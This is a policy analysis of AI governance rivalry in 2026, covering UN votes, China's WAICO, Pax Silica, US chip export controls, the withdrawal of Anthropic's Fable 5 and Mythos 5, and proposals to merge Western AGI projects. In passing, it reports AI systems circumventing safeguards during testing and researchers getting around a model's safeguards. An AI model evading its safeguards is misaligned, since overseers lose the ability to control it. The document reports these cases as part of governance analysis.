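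EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports the opponents' reasons, drawing on a UN press release. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Most of these governments had supported the panel nine months earlier, so they were not voting against having one.

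Russian outlets report 42 abstentions and EconoTimes reports 47. The figure of 47 is more likely because it brings the total to 183 countries, and 183 or 184 took part in two other votes at the same meeting. The full Assembly was due to vote on the draft in December.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China supports the UN's work on AI but has also founded its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan (2026) in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. A month later, 38 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries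 to choose*. A state that signs a treaty usually has to ratify it before being bound by it.

WAICO's announced purposes are to promote cooperation on AI and its governance and to support the technology's "healthy, orderly development". They do not include licensing or inspection, and China's doctrine makes such powers unlikely. In a paper submitted to a UN meeting in July 2026, the Chinese government argued that every country has the right to choose its own path of technological development, a principle it calls digital sovereignty. Giving inspectors the power to stop a member's training run would violate that principle.

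Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among policy specialists held a week after the signing. Some of the specialists thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and said that it had no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African membership is debatable, since about a third of the founders were African.

Members may also lose little by leaving. The specialists observed that China has helped other countries mainly by releasing models that anyone can download, including countries outside WAICO. WAICO could later offer exclusive benefits, such as computing power reserved for members, but it has grown quickly without them, probably because joining requires so little of members.

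WAICO is only partly a rival to the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and China voted for both the UN panel and the Russian resolution. China can therefore engage in forum shopping, using the UN when it has a majority there and WAICO when it wants an organisation without the United States.

### Pax Silica and the letter telling countries to choose

The United States launched its own partnership, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI equipment and critical minerals. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten more partners joined at a second summit in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU, which brought the total to 24. The summit also produced a broader statement in favour of AI growth, often called the AI Opportunity Statement, which the United States and 34 other governments signed.

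Pax Silica comes up in this debate mainly because its members control much of the chip supply chain, though it does not oversee frontier AI. Its members could in principle withhold chips from outsiders, a power that WAICO lacks. But several of the specialists whom Tanner and colleagues cite could not tell what Pax Silica offers its members, because it has published no plan. Its first funding programme was expected to produce three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a shipping project in Panama. Many members mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

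By August the State Department had drafted a letter to the governments that signed the June statement. The draft warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to a Reuters report relayed by Outlook India, and that countries could not combine Pax Silica with initiatives whose expectations conflicted with American ones. A US official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while promoting a competing vision of AI. China's embassy replied that such actions would stifle progress and serve nobody's interests.

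Reuters described an internal draft, which does not show that the government sent the letter or would have punished a country that ignored it. It is still unusual evidence of how a rivalry can force states to choose between organisations. The American side proposed the choice, while WAICO had not asked its members to leave Pax Silica. The two bodies did not regulate the same thing.

The country most affected was Kazakhstan, the only one known to have joined both camps. It entered Pax Silica on 25 June, hoping for investment, technology transfer and help with AI infrastructure, and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. In September, a month after the American draft became public, its leader also signed a Finnish and Norwegian appeal for international oversight of frontier AI. Kazakhstan has minerals that the United States wants and a long border with China, so it has good reasons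 not to choose between them. A country with less to offer might have to choose sooner.

### Attempts to start something stronger

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal at the UN on 21 September 2026, warning that capable AI systems had recently circumvented safeguards during testing (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories did not ask for a pause, but they wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems crossed agreed capability thresholds.

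Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 leaders among the signatories, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. According to the UN panel's first report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. An institution that included neither country would cover at most about a tenth of that computing power.

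Stubb told Politico he would prefer a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he wanted to leave the form open so that some governments would not reject the proposal just because it involved the UN, according to the Greek news site Enikos.gr's *AI*. So the organisers were already making the proposal less centralised to attract the United States before negotiations began.

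ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that France was absent because it wanted to lead an initiative of its own, and reports that Britain, also absent, preferred to develop standards through the G20 group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. Two days after the appeal, France called a Security Council meeting on AI, where its foreign minister argued for worldwide governance. At the same meeting, the United States opposed handing responsibility to international organisations, while China called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, recommended starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons.

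France then launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a company can probably keep these promises without changing much.

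Two weeks later Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. The UN's Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 to adopt. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

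| Initiative | Stage in early December 2026 | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian appeal | 22 leaders had signed at its launch | United States, China, Britain, France, India |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies signed | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| Guterres's framework | A request to all UN members | Nobody has agreed to it yet |
| Manchester Compact | A proposal for 2027 | Most countries have no seat of their own in the G20 |

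The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But it leaves out Taiwan, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU, although both are essential to making advanced chips. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States and China could each reject the compact or weaken it until it was acceptable to them.

### Countries that nobody invited

In 2024 an advisory body that Guterres had appointed examined seven prominent agreements and declarations on AI from outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, most of them in the developing world, had taken part in none of them, 68 had taken part in some, and seven had taken part in all. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) wrongly describes those seven as the only participants, which would leave 186 countries outside.

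The figure slightly overstates how exclusive the initiatives were. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so no more than seven countries could have joined them all. The sample also omits the recommendation on the ethics of AI that all UNESCO member states adopted in 2021. But the other six initiatives still excluded most of the world, and Mills argues that China is using this gap to win support.

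Exclusion is a plausible cause of rival bodies, because a state with no seat in the existing ones loses nothing by joining a new one. It explains why states joined WAICO better than it explains why WAICO was founded. China and Brazil had both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, one of the seven initiatives, so neither had been excluded. A small African state that had never had a seat had more reason to welcome China's invitation.

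This kind of fragmentation comes from having too many small clubs rather than one powerful centre, and a body open to everyone would reduce it. The UN dialogue is open to everyone, but that may not be enough. In the consultations before its first session, governments were the only group to rank help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Zambia abstained on the Russian resolution because poorer countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the second session. An AI authority that offered these countries only safety rules would not meet the need that many of them put first.

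### Three explanations for the record

One explanation is that states try to avoid central authority before it is established. American officials give this reason, and it fits Morse and Keohane's account of states that act in advance. The vote on nuclear command also supports it, since most opposition came from nuclear-armed states on both sides of the main rivalries.

The powers of the UN's scientific panel do not readily explain American behaviour towards it. The panel reviews research, and its chairs declined even to make policy recommendations in its first report. The United States let the General Assembly create the panel in August 2025 but objected to it six months later, although its powers had not changed. The American reversal on military AI between 2024 and 2025 also followed a change of president rather than a change in what the UN proposed. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue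 on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* adds that the Trump administration doubted the large-scale risks that would justify global rules, and that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". A government with these doubts has little reason to accept international oversight, however it is designed.

Another explanation is that the institutions grew out of an existing rivalry. WAICO cannot have been an attempt to escape a central AI authority, because none existed. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, thinks China sees UN governance as a way to reduce the American lead. It also notes that the American AI plan of 2025 made countering Chinese influence in international bodies a policy goal. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, links China's support for multilateral cooperation to its opposition to American export controls.

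Fear of central authority does not easily explain the difference between the two UN votes, though the comparison is rough. In February 2026, two countries voted against appointing the panel. In November, 57 voted against a Russian-written text whose stated purpose was to support it, although the panel had gained no power over anyone in between. Russia's sponsorship does not explain all 55 additional votes, because some of the change came from the draft's language on monopolies and from procedural objections.

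Membership of the two camps also suggests rivalry. WAICO had 29 founders and the AI Opportunity Statement had 35 signatories. If countries had joined each without regard to the other, about five would probably have joined both, but only Kazakhstan is known to have done so. Wealth and trade could explain some of this separation, since countries that make chips had more to gain from an American supply-chain partnership. They don't easily explain signatories such as El Salvador and Panama, which produce few chips but have close ties to the United States.

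A third explanation is that states align differently on chips, models and rules, so they don't form consistent blocs. India and Qatar joined Pax Silica early in 2026, yet both voted with China for the Russian resolution in November, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to Pax Silica, but their leaders signed an appeal for the kind of UN oversight that the United States rejects. Companies in some countries use both American and Chinese models, depending on price and availability.

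Most countries are better described as taking part in overlapping arrangements than as belonging to one of two opposing blocs, but this depends on the great powers tolerating it. India's votes in the General Assembly don't harm its relations with the United States as long as the American government treats them as separate from access to chips. The draft letter would have linked chip access to participation in organisations, though not to votes. If the United States or China began to punish countries for joining the other's initiatives, the overlapping arrangements could quickly become two blocs.

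Rivalry best explains why China and the United States built separate organisations, and mixed interests best explain how most other countries vote. Fear of authority remains a plausible explanation for the choices of the few states with valuable military or commercial programmes to protect. None of these choices shows whether members would leave a body that could stop a training run. But they suggest that making a body weak is not enough to win American support, since the United States voted against one that could only write reports.

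## How companies and governments respond when one state holds control

The United States rejects international control of AI but exercises considerable control itself. It decides who may buy the most advanced American chips, and in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from customers worldwide. No UN body has comparable power over AI, so the reactions of governments and companies to American control are the best available evidence of how they would respond to a strong central authority. But foreign governments never agreed to American control and have no vote on how it is used, so an authority that gave them a vote might provoke less resistance.

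### How a chokepoint works

Many global networks depend on a few central points, such as SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for payments. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that a state can exploit such a point if it has legal authority over it and suitable institutions at home. The state can then gather information about everyone who depends on the network, or use the "chokepoint effect" to deny its adversaries access. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage.

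Advanced chips fit this description well. American companies design most of them, and the United States can also restrict chips made in Taiwan because their production depends on American technology. Licensing also provides information, since sellers must identify their customers.

Farrell and Newman also discuss the problem of overuse and how targeted states respond. A state that has lost access, or fears losing it, has a reason to pay for an alternative even if it works less well, as European governments did with the Ariane rocket. If the same is happening with AI, we should see targeted states invest more in substitutes when restrictions tighten and keep using them after restrictions ease.

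### Chinese chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the limits several times since. In 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier rules. Chinese officials responded by pushing companies to switch to domestic chips, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. The US government later decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200, and from January 2026 it considered licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). But sales barely recovered, and H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in its second quarter.

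Eric Xu, a leader of the Chinese chip designer Huawei, said that people in China do not accept a future in which outsiders decide what they can buy. He admitted that imported chips are more powerful but argued that customers can count on getting Chinese ones. This is what the theory predicts. However, China had been subsidising its chip industry since 2014, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy.

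Chinese companies supplied less than half of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Morgan Stanley forecasts they will supply 86% by 2030. Huawei says it already outsells Nvidia in China. These figures overstate China's independence, because the Chinese share also rises when Nvidia sells less there.

Total production is a better measure. In September 2026, Somala and Bye estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei would produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei plans to double the power of its chips with each of three new generations by 2029, making each chip eight times as powerful. It would also have to triple the number of chips it makes just to match Nvidia's present output. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, because the controls limit its most important ways of expanding.

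Other evidence suggests that the controls still constrain China. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips, but that leading Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia chips for training. Huawei cannot meet demand even in China, so it has few chips to offer other countries. Chinese engineers have built a prototype of an advanced chipmaking machine, but analysts expect them to need several more years to match ASML in volume production.

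The controls have limited China's supply of chips more than the quality of its models, since its best open-weight model is only months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. An authority that controlled chips could therefore slow a determined outsider without keeping it far behind the frontier.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies found it quicker to use chips abroad than to make their own. As controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they apparently could lawfully rent them in these countries' data centres. Some may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026 the US government said its rules already required a licence for such purchases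 (Quartz, 2026).

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the rental of computing power from advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries under American arms embargoes. The data centre's location doesn't matter. Its owner also needs a licence to start serving these customers with chips it already has.

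The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Those chips would need more than four years at full speed to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that defined a frontier training run in 2024, so the rule should cover any data centre that could train such a model quickly. Linked data centres count together, but a Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts of computing power from many unlinked ones, which would be more useful for running models than for training them.

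Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. (Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* wrongly applies the 90 days to the whole rule.) The rule's effects are therefore not yet visible, but Chinese developers seem to expect serious ones. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the developer Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to chips abroad.

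The United States has had to extend its control to more countries to keep the original restriction effective. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence unless they go to American companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls. Singapore is a member of Pax Silica, so the licence requirement now gives even a partner a reason to want another supplier.

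The US government was divided over the rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department issued the rule but described it as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction. The department had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, and had asked Congress for a new law to cover it. Companies could use this history to challenge the rule in court.

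### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A state can cut off access to a model much faster than the supply of chips. Customers keep the chips they have already bought, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone within hours.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the government could not lawfully have introduced such licensing without authority from Congress.

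Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers.

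MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It thought that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. But it complied, and repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

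The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day with additional safeguards. At first, the company restored Mythos 5 only to a small group of approved organisations, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The government approved a broad release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just punished a competitor. The administration completed its framework in August but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic points that remain unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether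 companies may share those models with foreign governments.

Adam Conner wrote both of these critiques, and the Center for American Progress generally opposes the administration, but others with different politics agree. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that there is no published threshold for when a company has broken its commitments. It also quotes an official, Emil Michael, saying that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Companies have a reason to comply with such a system even when they think it is wrong, because they cannot tell what would happen to them if they refused.

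The legal basis is also uncertain. Export law traditionally covers things that cross a border, but a hosted model's weights never leave the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The November chip rule removed an earlier control on exports of model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States has therefore dropped a published rule on models while keeping an unpublished framework.

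Trump's AI framework covers neither open-weight models nor Chinese developers, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that delaying American releases could help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. An international authority without China would have the same problem, because its rules would delay only the companies it could regulate.

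### Whether other governments sped up their own plans

Politicians in many countries described the withdrawal as a warning. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Indian commentators proposed a fund of $5 billion a year (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). The Canadian AI company Cohere reported a surge in enquiries from governments and companies, but it has a commercial interest because it sells its models as protection against this risk.

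Most of the plans came before the order. The European Commission published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order, and Canada's plan followed a day later. The research institute CNAS counts government-backed projects that aim to make a country more self-reliant in AI. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists 184 of them in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023.

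*AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制* (聯合新聞網, Taiwan, 2026) reports that 41 of the 184 projects were new in the first half of 2026. The other 143 came from the previous three years, an average of about 24 every six months, so the pace rose by about 70%. Only the last 18 days of that half-year came after the order, so earlier fears about dependence on the United States and the rapid progress of AI explain the increase better than the order does.

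The order may have made governments more willing to pay for their plans. HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake* reports that Canada agreed in autumn 2026 to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere in return for part of the company. Cohere had agreed in September to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) describes the merged company as offering governments models that no foreign supplier can switch off. Canada already had a plan and might have invested anyway, but June's events made the investment easier to defend.

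Most of these projects change what a country depends on without making it independent. The Taiwanese report cites an estimate that developers had used Nvidia chips to train 92% of the language models in such projects. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found that 23 of 40 projects that disclosed how they built their models had started at least partly from an existing open-weight model. A government can keep running such a model after its relations with the supplier break down, but it may struggle to get newer chips or a better base model. Chinese officials are also considering limits on foreign use of their country's most advanced models.

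European plans face further obstacles. The Commission wants to triple data centre capacity in five to seven years, but has not settled how to finance the wider package, which it expects to require €422 billion of investment over a decade. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some researchers favour joint investment, while others think Europe can't compete and should use contracts and trade policy to secure access. If a central authority guaranteed access, and governments believed the guarantee would hold in a crisis, fewer of them would need to build a rival.

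### Companies that moved or refused

Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, tried to leave China's control. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and cut most of its Chinese staff, and in December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. In January 2026, the Chinese government began reviewing whether the move and the sale had broken its technology export rules. In April it prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it.

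Manus was unusually easy to move because it built its product on other companies' models and did not need large data centres of its own. China could still reach it through its founders and its earlier work in the country. Other Chinese developers have a reason to try the same move, because the American chip rule applies based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Beijing's response to Manus makes such a move much riskier.

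A company can withdraw from a market more easily than it can leave a country. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, but kept its other services there. In July 2025 it also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, in protest at how the EU interpreted its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, while Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that decline to sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they do.

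In a dispute with the US Defense Department, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A month later an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* says that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

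Anthropic stayed in the United States and went to court, choosing what Hirschman calls voice over exit. Its case shows a danger of concentrating control in a government that is both regulator and customer. A company may accept safety tests but fear that officials will use them to punish it for an unrelated disagreement. Separating the body that licenses models from the departments that buy them would reduce this risk.

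### Companies and staff that asked for more control

Many people in the industry want stronger public authority. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Some companies would also prefer clear rules to the present system. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry longed for a return to regulation like that under the previous president, Joe Biden.

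In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes a general pause but calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Some of the measures could have this effect, since large companies can more easily afford assessments and evaluators. But the waiting period would mainly restrict the companies with the strongest models. If the American lead over China is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to half of it. Amodei could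 therefore be sincere and still need China to accept a similar limit.

A company also commits to less by asking for regulation than by obeying it. A developer that would like to slow down but fears losing its lead has a reason to want rules that bind everyone. It may withdraw its support if the final rules bind it more than its competitors. Anthropic is the best test case so far, because it obeyed an order it considered unjustified and still asked for a law that would let the government block releases. But refusing the order would have been illegal, so its compliance doesn't show that it would accept such a law if it had a choice.

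### What keeps companies in place

No leading American developer has moved abroad to escape these controls. The order against Anthropic kept Fable 5 offline for only 19 days, too short a time to make relocation worthwhile, and a frontier developer would find it hard to move in any case.

| What a developer needs | Why leaving is difficult | What could make leaving easier |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American licensing rules follow chips abroad | Another supplier with comparable chips |
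| Capital | Few places can finance and power the largest data centres | Wealthy governments that want an AI industry |
| Staff | Many researchers would not want to move | Rules that shut foreign employees out of their own company's models |
| Customers | The company could lose its home market | Foreign customers who fear American cut-offs |
| State support | The home government can block sales and investment | A host government strong enough to resist pressure |

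These ties reinforce each other. The Gulf states could offer a developer money and energy, for example, but its new data centres would still need American chips. Holland & Knight note that the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates unless the transaction involves only approved entities. Smaller companies that make applications, as Manus did, need fewer chips and so can move more freely.

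The ties would weaken if China began to export large numbers of good chips. A developer could then choose between two supply chains, but switching would replace dependence on one great power with dependence on the other. An authority that included both countries would leave companies with very few places to go, and so with little protection if it abused its powers.

### Federal and state control within the United States

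American states are in a similar dispute with the federal government, but they cannot lawfully leave. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July 2026. California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers, while other states have focused on issues such as hiring, privacy and chatbots.

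Many technology companies want one national standard because complying with dozens of different laws is expensive. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had opposed it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with laws his administration considered too burdensome. The order could not overturn any state's law, because that requires Congress or a court.

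The patchwork of state laws developed mainly because the federal government had not acted, so centralisation did not cause it. But the attempt to override those laws brought together states that otherwise disagree about AI, because they were being asked to give up their rules without getting a federal law in return. A national law with comparable protections might meet less resistance, particularly if states could enforce it or add stricter rules on local matters. This conflict is a version of the two dilemmas of federalism, since a centre strong enough to create common rules can also take away powers its members want to keep.

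A developer can't avoid a state's law just by moving to another state. New York's frontier AI law covers models used in the state as well as those developed there. A large state can therefore influence how a company behaves across the country, much as the EU can influence companies abroad.

### Merging Western developers into one project

A government could centralise control further by combining the leading Western developers into a single project to build AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that this would probably reduce racing between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to keep up with each other. The reduction could be small, because regulation can also slow competing companies and some of them compete to look responsible.

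One argument for a merger is that each extra project adds another chance of building an AI system that nobody can control. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one did. But projects that use similar methods would tend to make the same mistakes, so their risks would not be independent. The number of dangerous attempts also matters more than the number of organisations making them, and a single project might try as many designs as five smaller ones.

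The effect on China is harder to predict. Suppose Western developers would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If combining their chips let the Western developers finish in 18 months, they would have a year's lead and could use some of it for safety work. But if China responded with a merger that also saved it six months, the lead would return to six months and both sides would have less time to prepare. Forethought expects a Western merger to prompt China to speed up and to try harder to steal the models. A merged project might also be slower than separate ones, because of bureaucracy and because fewer teams would be trying different ideas.

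Supporters of a merger expect it to improve security, since the government would have fewer organisations to protect. Forethought accepts that stealing from a single project would probably be harder, but the project would also be a more valuable target. A government might be able to protect a few separate developers well, in which case a merger would add less security.

Forethought objects to a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. No competitor would have the knowledge and motive to expose the project's abuses, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to outsiders. Its managers would work more closely with the US government, which would make it easier for a small group to seize control. The founders could promise to let other companies sell access, or set up checks on the project's leaders, but those leaders could abandon either more easily than a company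 can ignore its competitors. Forethought therefore thinks centralisation is probably harmful on balance, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

A merger would also give other countries more reason to build their own systems. Allied governments were alarmed in June 2026 when the United States withdrew two models made by one company, even though they could still turn to other American developers. If a single project controlled all the most capable Western models, one decision could cut allies off from all of them. Some would probably respond by funding alternatives or relying more on Chinese models. Forethought's later proposal for a project shared among democracies could reduce this problem for member countries but not for others.

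The project's own staff might also want to break away, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI and set up a competitor in 2021. Under a legal monopoly, researchers who thought the project unsafe could complain or resign, but they could not lawfully start another frontier developer in a participating country. This would prevent a new race inside the West, but it would also remove one of the main ways to act on a serious disagreement about safety.

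American developers want a more limited form of cooperation and have asked Congress for protection from competition law so that they can work together against security threats, including model theft. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* would grant this protection only to companies that regularly release capable open-weight models after independent safety tests. These companies could then improve their security together while still watching and competing with each other. The open releases would make foreign governments less dependent on any one supplier, but would also give capable models to states and companies that no authority supervises.
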